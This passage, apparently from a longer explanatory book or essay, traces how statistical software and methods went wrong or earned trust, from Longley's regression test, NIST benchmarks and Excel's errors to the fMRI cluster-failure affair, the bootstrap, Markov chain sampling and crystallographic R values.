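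The third kind can ruin a calculation even when the machine makes no rounding errors. To calculate how a sound wave travels, a program divides space and time into small steps. In 1928 Courant, Friedrichs and Lewy showed that the result can go wrong however small the steps are, if the wave can cross more than one step of space in one step of time. Shrinking only the space steps then makes the problem worse, even though smaller steps would seem to give a more accurate answer. Users can estimate from condition numbers how measurement errors will affect the answer, but only if they know how large those errors are.

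The bound is also usually much larger than the actual error. With 1,000 equations and no growth, 3n³u is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, while the backward error that users measure is usually nearer 10⁻¹⁶. The theorem is therefore more useful for choosing a method than for predicting the accuracy of a particular answer.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a program that carries out the method incorrectly. If a programmer has typed the wrong index in a loop, the proof describes a different calculation from the one the machine is doing. Substituting the answer back into the original equations will usually reveal this kind of mistake, because the test doesn't depend on how the program solved them. It can't reveal a mistake in the equations themselves. When the human computers at Indiana used the wrong values in the physicist's optics calculation, their answers could have passed this check to the last figure.

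## How did statisticians discover that their programs gave wrong answers?

In the 1960s James Longley of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics solved a regression by hand on a desk calculator, then ran the same data through regression programs in use at the time. The programs' results differed from the hand solution and from one another, and some got even the first digit of a coefficient wrong. Longley (1967) concluded that most of the programs gave accurate answers only if users changed the data to fit the program or the program to fit the data.

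Wilkinson had published his general proof about elimination six years earlier, but many regression programs still used the steps that had worked on a desk calculator.

### Sixteen years of employment figures

Longley's data covered the United States from 1947 to 1962. The regression predicted total employment from six quantities: a price index, gross national product (GNP), unemployment, the size of the armed forces, the population aged 14 and over, and the year. The data still come with R, a free programming language for statistics, and R Documentation's *Longley's Economic Regression Data* presents them as a well-known example of a highly collinear regression.

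Explanatory variables are collinear when some of them nearly determine the others. Prices, GNP and population all rose fairly steadily after the war, so the other five variables predict the year to within about two months. The year's own weight has to be estimated from only those two months of leftover variation. A regression with a higher weight on GNP and a lower weight on the year would predict employment almost as well. This is the problem of the nearly parallel lines again, with more unknowns. After rescaling the columns to a common size, the condition number is about 43,000.

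Programs that formed the normal equations squared that number, to about 1.9 billion. A calculation can then lose about nine digits, and many computers of the time normally kept only seven or eight.

### The same failure with three numbers

The numbers 1,000,001, 1,000,002 and 1,000,003 have an average of 1,000,002, so their differences from it are −1, 0 and 1. The variance is the sum of the squared differences, 2, divided by one less than the number of values, also 2, which gives 1.

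Textbooks also taught a shortcut that suited desk machines, because the operator could build up both sums in one pass through the data:

variance = (sum of the squares − (sum of the values)² / n) / (n − 1)

A computer that keeps eight digits gets this:

| Step | Exact | Eight digits |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the squares | 3,000,012,000,014 | 3,000,012,000,000 |
| (Sum of the values)² / 3 | 3,000,012,000,012 | 3,000,012,000,000 |
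| Difference | 2 | 0 |

The computed variance is therefore 0. Both large numbers are correct to eight digits, but they differ only in the thirteenth, so subtracting them cancels every digit the machine kept. With other data, the shortcut can even give a negative variance. An operator whose desk machine held all thirteen digits would have got the right answer, so the formula became dangerous only when people moved it to computers.

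The simplest fix is to subtract the average first, which takes a second pass through the data. Subtracting any number close to the average also works. Taking 1,000,000 from each value leaves 1, 2 and 3, and the shortcut then gives 14 − 12 = 2, so the variance is 1. A program can also work in one pass by updating the average and the sum of squared distances from it as it reads each value. After two values the average is 1,000,001.5 and the sum is 0.5. The third value is 1.5 above the old average and 1 above the new one. Multiplying these gives 1.5, which brings the sum to 2. No step needs more than eight digits.

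The sums in the normal equations are the same kind of shortcut, so subtracting averages helps there too. It cuts the condition number of Longley's problem to about 110, so solving the normal equations loses about four digits instead of nine. Better programs avoid the normal equations and work directly on the table of data. R's standard regression function does this with a modified LINPACK routine.

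### Was the exact answer worth having?

Longley treated the numerically accurate solution as the goal. Beaton, Rubin and Barone doubted that it should be, in *The Acceptability of Regression Solutions* (a 1972 research bulletin, published as a journal article in 1976). Published figures are rounded, so they added small random amounts to the data, within the rounding error, and solved the regression again many times. They concluded that the numerically accurate solution was probably an unreasonable estimate of the coefficients, because errors in the data and a badly chosen model could matter more than the method of calculation.

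The exact solution looks odd because it gives GNP and population negative weights, as if employment fell when either grew and nothing else changed. The weight on the price index is 15.06, with a standard error of 84.9. A good program can calculate that weight to a dozen digits, but the standard error is too large to tell whether the true weight is positive or negative.

How much rounding matters depends on which figures count as rounded. If the year does, its error of up to six months either way is much larger than the two months that the regression relies on, but a calendar year is a label rather than a measurement. GNP is a better example. The part of it that the other variables don't predict is typically about $2.3 billion, 1% of the total or less, and official statisticians often revise GNP by that much.

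The program's accuracy still matters. An accurate program prints the standard error of 84.9 next to the coefficient of 15.06, which shows the user that the coefficient is unreliable. With an inaccurate program, the user can't tell whether a strange coefficient comes from the data or from the arithmetic.

### Data with certified answers

Longley's data became a standard test, and others added more. In August 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a collection of such tests on the web. According to NIST's *Statistical Reference Datasets (StRD)*, the collection has 58 data sets, including Longley's, for summary statistics, analysis of variance, and linear and nonlinear regression. For the linear problems, NIST carried 500 digits through every step, so rounding could not affect the certified answers. Nonlinear problems have no direct solution, so NIST certified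 the best answer it could find and required at least two algorithms and packages to give the same result.

NIST's *STRD Background Information* (2018) also warns that a package can pass every test and still fail on a user's own data. Passing gives some assurance, because these data sets have exposed errors in other software.

B. D. McCullough of Drexel University made the collection a routine test for statistical packages. In 1998 he proposed that testers also check a package's probability functions and random numbers. Testers usually report the number of correct digits. If the certified answer is 0.1 and a package returns 0.1001, the relative error is one in a thousand, which counts as three correct digits.

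McCullough and Heiser report that developers usually corrected the errors that testers found. Stata, which sells a statistical package, publishes the package's results on the NIST data. The volunteers who maintained Gnumeric, a free spreadsheet, took a few weeks to fix every error McCullough had found in it.

Microsoft took much longer, and McCullough and two coauthors published a new paper, under almost the same title, on nearly every version of Excel. *On the accuracy of statistical procedures in Microsoft Excel 2000* (McCullough, 2002) found that the problems of Excel 97 remained and that an attempted repair had made one random number generator worse. Keeling and Pavur note that Excel's standard deviations were inaccurate on the harder NIST data, and a blog post, *statistical software evaluation*, mentions that Excel calculated them with a single-pass formula. Excel 2003 corrected standard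 deviations, analysis of variance and linear regression. But McCullough reported in *On the accuracy of statistical procedures in Microsoft Excel 2003* that its new random number generator, which should have produced numbers between 0 and 1, also produced negative ones.

The most misleading failure was in Solver, the Excel tool that many textbooks recommended for nonlinear regression. McCullough and Heiser (2008), in *On the accuracy of statistical procedures in Microsoft Excel 2007*, ran it on a NIST problem with 14 observations and two unknowns, whose certified values are about 238.9 and 0.00055. Solver stopped at 454.1 and 0.00027 and displayed a message that it had converged. Its other algorithm left the first unknown at the starting value of 500 and fit the data even worse, but Solver displayed a message that all optimality conditions were satisfied. Solver found the right answer on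 16 of the 27 nonlinear problems, but users could not tell from its messages which 16.

Statisticians had been criticizing Excel in print since 1994. In *On the accuracy of statistical procedures in Microsoft Excel 2010*, Mélard found that Microsoft had finally corrected most of the probability functions. Microsoft might have fixed only the cases that critics had published, so Mélard obtained the larger file of test cases from which another tester had drawn published examples. Excel also did well on the unpublished cases, which suggests that Microsoft had improved the methods themselves. Mélard still found weaknesses, especially for very small probabilities.

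Recent tests show that ordinary calculations are now mostly reliable. *4Cast Lab* (2026), a paper by the developers of a statistics program that runs in a web browser, reports at least six correct digits on every problem with one right answer except a notoriously hard polynomial from the NIST collection. On that problem the program got 5.9 digits, and the established package used for comparison got 5.6.

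Less common calculations get less scrutiny. *Spectroscopy* (2025) published a complaint that NIST has certified results for only a few algorithms. In *orderStatMoments* (2026), developers compared several tools that calculate the expected size of the smallest value in a sample, the second smallest and so on. One tool was accurate to about a millionth for samples of up to 101 but lost its accuracy for samples of 501 or more. Both the complaint and the comparisons come from people promoting their own software, though anyone can rerun the comparisons.

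### Resting brains with significant activity

In the 2010s brain-imaging researchers found a failure that no set of certified answers would have revealed. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. Researchers test each voxel for activity, and with so many tests, some voxels will look active by chance. They usually try to limit the chance of even one false positive anywhere in the brain, called the familywise error rate, to 5%.

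Many studies test clusters of neighboring voxels. The software first keeps every voxel that passes a preliminary threshold, such as p = 0.01, then calculates whether any cluster of those voxels is too large to be due to chance. The result depends on how similar the noise is in nearby voxels, because similar noise produces large clusters by chance.

In *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015) tested the three most common fMRI packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, on scans with a known right answer. They took scans of 396 healthy people at rest and invented a schedule of tasks that none of them had performed. In one version of the test, they drew 20 people at random, split them into two groups of ten and ran a package to look for a difference between the groups. No real difference existed, so any significant cluster was a false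 positive. They did this 1,000 times for each combination of settings, almost two million analyses in all.

About 5% of the analyses should have produced a false positive. When the packages tested voxels one at a time, the rate was usually at or below that. When they tested clusters with the 0.01 threshold, it reached 60%. A stricter threshold of 0.001 brought the rate much closer to 5%, though it was usually still above that. Many researchers used an informal rule, accepting any cluster of at least ten voxels that passed 0.001. With nearly all the tools, this rule gave false positives in 50% to 90% of analyses.

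The final paper, *Cluster failure* (2016), extended the work to three million analyses and reported a worst-case false-positive rate of 70%, which came from a single combination of site, package and settings. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2017), in *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al.*, agreed that using this figure had given too pessimistic a picture.

The main cause was that the packages assumed the similarity in noise between voxels fades with distance along a bell-shaped curve, and equally fast everywhere in the brain. In real scans it fades more slowly at long range and varies from place to place, so large accidental clusters are more common than the formulas predict. A permutation test avoids both assumptions. It repeatedly reshuffles which people belong to which group, records the largest cluster each time, and compares the real result with that list. It held the false-positive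 rate near 5% for comparisons of two groups, but not always when testing a single group. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, later got the single-group test to 5% by cleaning artifacts out of the scans and testing for both increases and decreases.

### A bug and a number

While investigating AFNI's high false-positive rates, Eklund and colleagues also found a bug about 15 years old in the program that calculates how large a cluster must be to count as significant. The program searched too small an image for accidental clusters, so it set the minimum size too low. *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) collects several headlines that wrongly attributed the whole problem to this bug, including "A bug in fMRI software could invalidate 15 years of brain research".

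In one example, fixing the bug lowered AFNI's false-positive rate from 31.0% to 27.1% with the 0.01 threshold, and from 11.5% to 8.6% with the 0.001 threshold. The bug therefore accounted for about a seventh of the excess over the expected 5% in the first case, and almost half in the second. Eklund and colleagues call its effect minor, which is fair for the results that caused the alarm but less so for careful AFNI users, who chose the stricter threshold.

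The paper also stated that its results called into question some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the whole literature. Nichols came to regret that number and worked out a better one in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog. About 80% of the 40,000 papers contained original data, and 59% of those corrected for multiple tests. Of the corrected studies, 79% tested clusters, and 24% of those used a threshold of 0.01 or looser, which leaves about 3,500 papers. By the same method, about 13,000 papers had not corrected for multiple tests at all. The journal at first declined to publish a correction, on the grounds that it changed an interpretation and not a fact, but then agreed.

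Even the 3,500 are not all wrong, since a biased test can still correctly detect a strong effect. Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada (2016), in *Which Findings from the Functional Neuroimaging Literature Can We Trust?*, reanalyzed the task studies that Eklund and colleagues had used. They controlled the expected share of false positives among the reported clusters, which is less strict than limiting the chance of even one, and found most of the original clusters trustworthy.

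*Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* defended SPM's method, arguing that it fails only with a loose threshold and that specialists already knew this. If so, many users had not learned it. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, from 2018, found that 53% of studies testing clusters still used a threshold looser than 0.001 or did not report one. Most users of FSL kept its default, 0.01.

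### What a benchmark can catch

Statistical software had by now failed because of wrong arithmetic, wrong code and wrong assumptions, and these call for different tests.

| Kind of error | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | A variance of 0 for three different numbers | Data with certified answers |
| Wrong code | The AFNI bug | Certified answers, if they cover that procedure, or reading the program |
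| Wrong assumptions | The shape of the noise in brain scans | Real data in which the truth is known |

A program can do its arithmetic correctly and still be wrong because it computes the wrong thing. After a regression, users often plot the errors against a normal distribution to see whether they follow it. McCullough and Heiser found that Excel's version of this plot used the variable being predicted instead of the errors, and a uniform distribution instead of a normal one. NIST's data sets come with certified values for numbers such as coefficients and standard deviations, but not for plots, so a package could make this mistake and still match all of them.

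Some cases are hard to classify. Excel's function for fitting exponential growth takes logarithms of the data and fits a straight line to them. McCullough and Heiser call this a crude approximation because it doesn't minimize the squared errors in the original units. But the method is reasonable when errors grow in proportion to the data. The fault lies mainly in Microsoft's help file, which presents it as equivalent to least squares on the original data.

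Benchmarks can't test a model's assumptions because they supply the model along with the data. SPM and FSL could have evaluated their cluster formulas to fifteen digits and still produced the same false positives. Comparing the packages would not have helped much either, because all three assumed the same shape of noise. Eklund and colleagues could expose the problem only because other laboratories had made hundreds of resting scans public.

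### Leaving a record

Packages also made it harder for anyone else to find a mistake. The short instructions that early SPSS users wrote were a complete record of the analysis, but that record often disappeared when menus replaced typed instructions. Marwick (2015), in *Computers Broke It. Computers Can Fix It*, points out that mouse movements leave few traces, especially when someone is cleaning data in a spreadsheet. A reader of the finished paper then can't tell which rows the researcher deleted.

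Marwick's remedy is a script, a file of commands that carries out the whole analysis from raw data to final figures. Anyone can read it, rerun it or change one step to see whether the result holds. Marwick expected journals to start requiring scripts and data as younger researchers learned these habits. According to research by the statistician Victoria Stodden, the main objection is the time it takes to tidy and document files for other people. Some menu-driven programs now write the script themselves. The developers of 4Cast Lab ran 37 scripts exported by their program and had to correct four problems in the code, although every script worked.

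A script also repeats its mistakes. In 2019 chemists found that a widely shared script for predicting how molecules appear in a common laboratory measurement could give different answers on different operating systems, because it relied on the order in which the computer listed its files. Vice's *A code glitch may have caused errors* reported that over 100 papers might be affected, though not all the papers that cited the method had used the script.

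Because the script was public, other chemists could find the fault and warn its users. Eklund and colleagues likewise write that they could identify the AFNI bug only because the program was open source. Checking the old brain studies is harder because it requires the original scans or full statistical maps. They write in their corrected paper that poor archiving makes it unlikely that anyone can redo the problematic analyses.

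## How did simulation become an accepted form of statistical argument?

Eklund and colleagues discredited the brain-imaging formulas by counting false positives in about three million analyses, not by proving a theorem. Statisticians had been testing formulas against random samples since at least 1908, but for decades they treated these tests as a supplement to mathematical derivation. The accepted justification for a method was a formula derived from assumptions about the data, and most users looked up its values in a printed table.

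### Formulas and printed tables

William Gosset, a Guinness brewer who published as "Student", needed to judge averages of very few measurements. The usual method treated the sample's standard deviation, s, as exact and used a table of the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve. But s is unreliable with ten measurements or fewer, so Gosset (1908), in *The Probable Error of a Mean*, worked out a curve that allows for this. For ten measurements, the normal table gives odds of about 7,000 to 1 that the true mean is no more than 1.3s above the sample mean, while Gosset's curve gives odds of about 550 to 1.

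Gosset still assumed that the measurements came from a normal distribution. A small sample gives almost no information about whether they do, and since he had to assume "some law of distribution", he thought it better to choose one that people had already tabulated.

Before Gosset found the curve, he tried to find it by sampling from cards. He wrote the heights and finger lengths of 3,000 criminals on pieces of cardboard, shuffled them and drew them in fours, which gave him 750 samples from a population whose true mean he knew. The cards mattered because his derivation had a gap. He had calculated a few properties of the distribution of s², noticed that they matched a known family of curves and assumed that the other properties matched too. Even so, he presented the cards as a practical test of his equations. Ronald Fisher later supplied the missing proof.

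Fisher's *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925) brought statistical tests to working biologists, though he noted that exact ones existed for only a few cases. One test measures the mismatch between the counts a hypothesis predicts and the counts observed. P is the chance of a mismatch at least that large if the hypothesis is true. An earlier table by Elderton gave P to six decimals for whole-number mismatches from 1 to 30. Copyright kept Fisher from reprinting it, so he made a table that gave the mismatch for each of a few selected values of P.

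In one of Fisher's examples, a cross of primulas gave a mismatch of 10.87. A reader with his table could see that P was between 0.01 and 0.02, but not that it was about 0.012. Fisher wrote that researchers would not often go astray with "a conventional line at .05". That line falls at 1.96 standard deviations on the normal curve, or nearly 2, and Fisher called it a convenient limit.

Copyright was only one reason for the 5% level. Fisher also thought that researchers rarely needed the exact value of P, and two standard deviations is easy to remember. But anyone using a table with a few columns could do little more than check which column a result had reached. According to the review *Statistical significance*, Fisher took a P below 0.05 to mean only that the experiment was worth repeating.

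Statistical packages now print P to any number of digits, but the significance threshold is still in use. In 2016 the American Statistical Association warned against basing conclusions only on whether P passes a threshold. Matthews (2026) finds that the most widely cited recent proposal for reform is to move the threshold to 0.005.

### Resampling the data in hand

In *Computer-Intensive Methods in Statistics*, Diaconis and Efron (1983) write that statisticians using the older methods usually had to assume that their data followed a bell-shaped curve, and concentrated on a few quantities, such as the average, that they could analyze mathematically. Someone who wanted to know how far to trust the contour lines on a map of acid rain had no formula to use.

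The ideal way to find out how much an estimate varies would be to collect many new samples. Bradley Efron of Stanford proposed treating the one available sample as a stand-in for the population it came from. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, sets out three steps:

1. Give each of the n observed values the same probability, 1/n.
2. Draw n values at random with these probabilities, allowing repeats. This is a resample.
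3. Calculate the estimate for the resample. Its spread over all possible resamples approximates its spread over real samples.

Suppose five customers wait 2, 4, 5, 9 and 14 minutes, so the median wait is 5. One resample might be 4, 14, 4, 2 and 5, with a median of 4. A resample has a median of 2 only if at least three of its five draws are 2, and the chance of that is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058. Similar reasoning gives the probabilities of the other medians.

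| Median of the resample | 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.058 | 0.260 | 0.365 | 0.260 | 0.058 |

The standard deviation of this distribution, about 2.9 minutes, is the bootstrap estimate of how much the median varies from one group of five customers to another, and calculating it does not require assuming a bell-shaped curve.

Five values allow only 3,125 resamples, but 15 values allow more than 400 quadrillion. Most estimates have no shortcut like the one above, so a program draws resamples at random. In 1,000 resamples of the waiting times, we would expect a median of 5 about 365 times, and about two runs in three would give a count between 350 and 380. Cutting this simulation error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many resamples. More resamples cannot reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only five customers.

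Diaconis and Efron applied the bootstrap to 15 law schools, where the correlation between entering students' college grades and their admission test scores was 0.776. Of 1,000 resamples, 680 gave a correlation between 0.654 and 0.908, so they put the typical error at half that range, about 0.127. At five minutes per correlation on a desk calculator, the 1,000 would have taken 83 hours. In 1979 Efron estimated that 1,000 resamples of a problem with 40 observations would cost $4 on Stanford's computer. In *To Think Like a Statistician*, Efron (2026) called the bootstrap "a child of the computer age".

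The economist Julian Simon had already taught resampling in a 1969 textbook, over the objections of an editor. Simon recalled that it did not spread through universities and laboratories even as "a trickle". Expensive computing probably explains part of the difference between how his work and Efron's were received. Efron also connected the method to theory that statisticians respected. He showed that the jackknife, an older technique that recalculates an estimate with one value left out at a time, approximates the bootstrap. He also showed that the bootstrap works for the median in large samples, while the jackknife fails because its variance estimate is the correct one multiplied by a random factor that averages 2.

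Yet Efron's paper contains little general theory and proceeds by examples, several of which are simulations. In one, he drew 200 samples of 13 values from a known distribution and used the bootstrap to estimate the typical error of the median from each. The correct value, on the scale he used, was 0.95. The estimates averaged 1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.31, so the method was nearly right on average but often off by a third for a single sample.

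### Where the bootstrap fails

The bootstrap fails for the maximum of a sample, because the maximum depends on one extreme value and the sample contains no information about what lies beyond it. The longest wait above was 14 minutes. No resample can have a longer one, and the chance that a resample includes the 14-minute wait is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Taken literally, this means that two times in three, another five customers would have a longest wait of exactly 14 minutes. Collecting more data hardly helps, because the chance of including the longest wait never falls below 63%.

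The basic method also goes wrong when neighboring observations are related. Drawing daily temperatures one at a time breaks the link between one day and the next, and the result usually looks more certain than it is. Statisticians avoid this by drawing whole blocks of consecutive days. Resampling cannot fix an unrepresentative sample, because every resample has the same bias.

Older methods can also be better when their assumptions hold. Efron and Gong (1983) wrote that a good analysis based on a specific distribution can be far more efficient than the alternatives, which they described as "comparatively crude but trustworthy". Trusting these alternatives requires knowing where they fail, as with the maximum, because a program still prints a standard error in those cases.

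### Keeping some data out of the fit

Cross-validation estimates how well a model will predict new data. Take four points with heights 1, 3, 2 and 4 at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. A cubic curve passes through all of them, while the best straight line misses by up to 0.9, so the cubic looks better. If we leave out the last point and fit the other three, the parabola through them predicts −2 at x = 4 and the best line predicts 3, while the true height is 4. Leaving out each point in turn gives an average squared error of 20 for the parabolas and 1.3 for the lines.

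The data point left out in cross-validation is an independent check because it was not used to fit the model. Hinkley (2008), in *Bootstrap Methods*, notes that Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey advocated both cross-validation and the jackknife in a 1968 book. Cross-validation is laborious by hand, since a data set of 200 observations can require 200 separate fits.

Efron's 1979 paper compares cross-validation with the bootstrap on a rule for sorting observations into two groups, built from ten examples of each. Testing the rule on those same examples made its error rate look about 6 percentage points lower than it really was. Both methods estimated this gap well on average. But the cross-validation estimates varied more between data sets, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points against 2.6 for the bootstrap, which made them less reliable for a researcher with only one small data set.

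Cross-validation also loses its value if the researcher uses the reserved data to make choices. Someone who tries fifty models and reports the lowest error on the reserved points has picked a model that fits those points partly by luck. Crystallographers faced the same temptation when they adopted the free R value, which applies cross-validation to crystal structures.

### Sampling with a Markov chain

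In Bayesian statistics, a researcher starts with a probability for each possible value of an unknown and uses the data to revise it. The formula for the revised probabilities is easy to write, except for a constant that makes them add up to 1. Finding that constant requires summing the rest of the formula over every combination of values the unknowns could take. Ten unknowns with 100 possible values each have 10²⁰ combinations. Bayesian statisticians therefore mostly used models simple enough to work out the sum exactly with algebra.

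Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues, working on a physics problem at Los Alamos, published a way around this in 1953. Their program moved at random from one possibility to another, following rules that made it visit each in proportion to its probability. Such a sequence, in which each step depends only on the current position, is called a Markov chain, and physicists call calculation by random sampling Monte Carlo.

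Suppose an unknown has three possible values in a row, A, B and C, and the formula gives them weights of 1,000, 1 and 3,000. At each step, the program tosses a coin to choose the neighbor on the left or the right, and stays where it is if there is no neighbor on that side. If the neighbor has a larger weight, the program moves there. If the neighbor has a smaller weight, the program moves with a probability equal to the smaller weight divided by the larger. In the long run it spends 25% of its steps at A, 75% at C and almost none at B. The rule uses only ratios, so nobody has to calculate the constant.

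Few statisticians paid attention until 1990, when Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith showed that a related procedure, the Gibbs sampler, could handle many ordinary statistical models. One of their examples used the failure records of ten pumps at a nuclear plant. Each pump has its own failure rate, and an eleventh unknown describes how the rates are spread. It is easy to draw a plausible rate for each pump if the spread is known, and to draw a plausible spread if the ten rates are known. The program alternates between these two steps thousands of times.

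The user supplies the data, the model and a starting guess. The program returns a long list of draws, each with a value for all eleven unknowns. The user throws away the early draws, which depend on the starting guess, and estimates probabilities by counting the rest. If one pump's failure rate is higher than another's in 90% of the remaining draws, the probability that it fails more often is about 90%.

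These answers are reliable only if the chain has run long enough. In the three-value example, a chain that starts at A has a 78% chance of still being there after 500 steps, and on average it needs about 4,000 steps to reach C, the most probable value. In a real model, the chain would move among a range of plausible values around A and appear to be working. Mathematicians have proved that such chains eventually converge, but how soon depends on where the probable regions are and how hard it is to cross between them, which is what the user is trying to find out. Mathematicians have also proved useful limits on the time required for some simple models, but not for a typical applied model.

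### Several chains and known answers

In 1992 Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin recommended running several chains from widely separated starting points and comparing them. Suppose two chains of 1,000 draws each have a variance of 1 and averages of 0 and 2. The variance of the two averages is 2, and adding this to the variance within the chains gives about 3. Dividing that by the variance within the chains and taking the square root gives a measure called R-hat, here about 1.73. If the averages were 0 and 0.1, R-hat would be 1.002. For years the usual advice was to keep running the chains until R-hat fell below 1.1. In 2021 a group that included Gelman proposed a threshold of 1.01.

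R-hat would catch the three-value problem if one chain started at A and another at C, but if both started at A, they would agree with each other and be wrong. Charles Geyer argued in the same journal issue for one very long run, because several short chains might all stop too early. In 1996 Mary Kathryn Cowles and Bradley Carlin reviewed 13 diagnostics and concluded that each could miss the kind of failure it was meant to detect. A bad result is therefore stronger evidence that a chain has not settled than a good result is that it has.

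Another check, like Gosset's work with cards, starts from a known truth. A researcher picks values for the unknowns, generates artificial data from them, runs the sampler and sees whether it recovers the chosen values. Over many repetitions, 90% probability intervals should contain the true values 90% of the time. In 2006 Samantha Cook, Gelman and Rubin turned this idea into a general test for Bayesian software. The test can expose both coding errors and chains that stop too early, but it uses only artificial data that follow the model, so it can't show whether real pumps do.

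### What should count as evidence?

Well before computing was cheap, Tukey's *The Future of Data Analysis* (1962) described data analysis as a science rather than a branch of mathematics, because its final test is experience and not logical consistency. He preferred an approximate answer to the right question over an exact answer to the wrong one. By 1986 he had added an economic argument, which Higgins quotes in *Statistics and Technology* (2004). He argued that statisticians should spend more of their time calculating, because calculation kept getting cheaper while proving theorems did not.

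Higgins, a statistician at Kansas State University, thinks simulation gave statistics an experimental side like that of physics, but he also shows that the experiments can be bad. An influential 1972 paper concluded that methods based on ranks were too weak for serious work, which Higgins says was wrong and the result of poorly designed simulations. Other simulations supported a shortcut in which researchers replaced their data with ranks and then ran the standard analysis. Because a simulation is evidence only about the situations it covers, these missed the shortcut's failure in tests of whether one treatment changes the effect of another. Later researchers exposed the problem with a simulation in 1989 and with theory in 1991.

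Leo Breiman of Berkeley took Tukey's argument further in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He estimated that 98% of statisticians assumed a model of how nature produced the data and then drew conclusions about the model. He belonged to the other 2%, who treated nature's mechanism as unknown and judged a method by how well it predicted data that had not been used to fit it.

One of Breiman's examples used records of 155 hepatitis patients. Logistic regression, a standard model, made wrong survival predictions for 17.4% of the patients not used to fit it. Breiman's random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each grown on its own bootstrap resample, and its error rate was 12.3%. The two methods also gave different results for which medical measurements mattered most. Breiman argued that conclusions about nature drawn from a model that predicts poorly may be wrong,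 even if the model is standard.

The journal printed four replies, two of them broadly sympathetic. David Cox objected that a statistician should start from a scientific question and not from the data. He added that prediction often matters most when conditions change, but data held out for testing come from the old conditions. Efron thought Breiman seemed to favor "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle" and argued that the purpose of science is to open the boxes. A doctor who can predict which patients will die may still not know what would save them, so Breiman's test suits some questions much better than others.

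Efron's position was between the two camps. In 1998 he wrote that a revival of Fisher's ideas was going unnoticed behind "the dazzle of modern computational methods". Nearly twenty years after Breiman's paper, he was no more alarmed by prediction algorithms. Efron (2019) called deep learning a recognizable kind of regression, which statisticians had 200 years of experience with. *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* (Efron, 2020) likewise treats such algorithms as much larger-scale successors to regression.

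### Exact tables and approximate runs

Two people who estimate the same P by simulation can get different values, unlike two people who look it up in Gosset's table. Suppose a researcher reshuffles the data 1,000 times and gets a result at least as extreme as the real one 48 times. The estimate of P is 0.048, with a standard error of 0.007, so a colleague who starts from different random numbers could easily get 0.055, which is on the other side of Fisher's 0.05 threshold. Cutting the standard error to 0.001 takes about 46,000 reshuffles. That takes little computing time today, and the researcher can calculate in advance how many are needed because each reshuffle is independent of the others.

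Successive draws from a Markov chain resemble one another, so 10,000 of them may carry no more information than a few hundred independent draws. Users estimate the equivalent number of independent draws from the chain itself, and that estimate is wrong if the chain has missed a region of the distribution. The pump analyst can choose a more realistic model than Gosset's users, who had to accept a bell-shaped curve that ten measurements could not test. But to judge the answer, readers then need to know the number of chains, their starting points and the diagnostics.

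## How can a crystal structure fit its data and still be wrong?

After fitting atoms into a map, a crystallographer improves the model by refinement, in which a program repeatedly shifts the atoms to bring the calculated beams closer to the measured ones. For decades, the main evidence that a finished model was right was a single number, the R value:

R = Σ | |Fo| − k|Fc| | / Σ |Fo|

Here |Fo| is the measured height of a beam's wave, |Fc| is the height calculated from the model, and k puts the two on the same scale. Suppose three beams have measured heights of 100, 60 and 40, and the model gives 90, 66 and 36. The mismatches are 10, 6 and 4, so R is 20/200, or 0.10.

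*Structural Quality Assurance* (Laskowski, 2003) puts typical published R values for proteins at about 0.20, and those for a completely random structure at 0.40 to 0.60. A high R value is a useful warning that a structure may be wrong. *On vital aid* (Kleywegt, 2009) describes two structures from 2004 in which using the wrong X-ray wavelength had led to a unit cell of the wrong size. One had an R value above 0.3, although its data were detailed enough for a much better fit, and correcting the cell lowered the R value by about 0.1. A low R value turned out to be much weaker evidence that a structure is right.

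### Adding parameters

Each atom in a protein model usually has four adjustable numbers, or parameters. Three give its position, and one describes how far the atom is spread out around that position. Suppose a program adds a water molecule to the model above and moves it until the calculated heights are 98, 61 and 37, which lowers R to 0.03. This is poor evidence that the crystal contains a water molecule there, because the program would have kept whichever position matched the data best. The program could also have given the extra atom no weight, so adding an atom can never make the best possible fit worse.

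This does little harm when there are many more measurements than parameters. The number of measurements depends on the resolution, which is the size of the finest detail in the data. Crystallographers give it in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a meter, and smaller values are better. According to Kleywegt's course page *Types of errors*, there may be 10 or 20 measurements for each parameter at 1 Å, but only about one to three at 2 Å and usually fewer than one at 3 Å. Refinement programs partly make up for the shortage by holding bond lengths and angles close to values known from small molecules.

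Discarding measurements also lowers R, particularly if they come from weak beams that the model fits badly. Kleywegt (2006), in *Model versus experimental data*, concludes that R is meaningful only when the measurements and restraints greatly outnumber the parameters.

The R value could be misleading, as it was for ferredoxin I, a protein that carries electrons. A structure deposited in 1981 had an R value of 0.262 at 2.0 Å but was completely wrong because the crystallographers had misidentified the crystal's symmetry. Laskowski attributes the good fit to 344 water molecules, many of them far from the protein, which has only 107 amino acids. At four parameters each, the water molecules gave the program 1,376 extra numbers to adjust. The crystallographers' corrected structure of 1988 had the right fold but an R value of 0.35 at 2.7 Å, so anyone comparing the two by resolution and R would have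 picked the wrong one.

### Chains traced the wrong way

A protein is a long chain of amino acids, each with its own side group. To build a model, crystallographers must follow the chain through the map and decide which amino acid goes where. At 3 Å they can usually trace the path, but at 4 Å the side groups are hard to make out. The loops between regular stretches move more and often leave only faint density. Kleywegt writes that no two crystallographers given the same data will ever produce identical final models.

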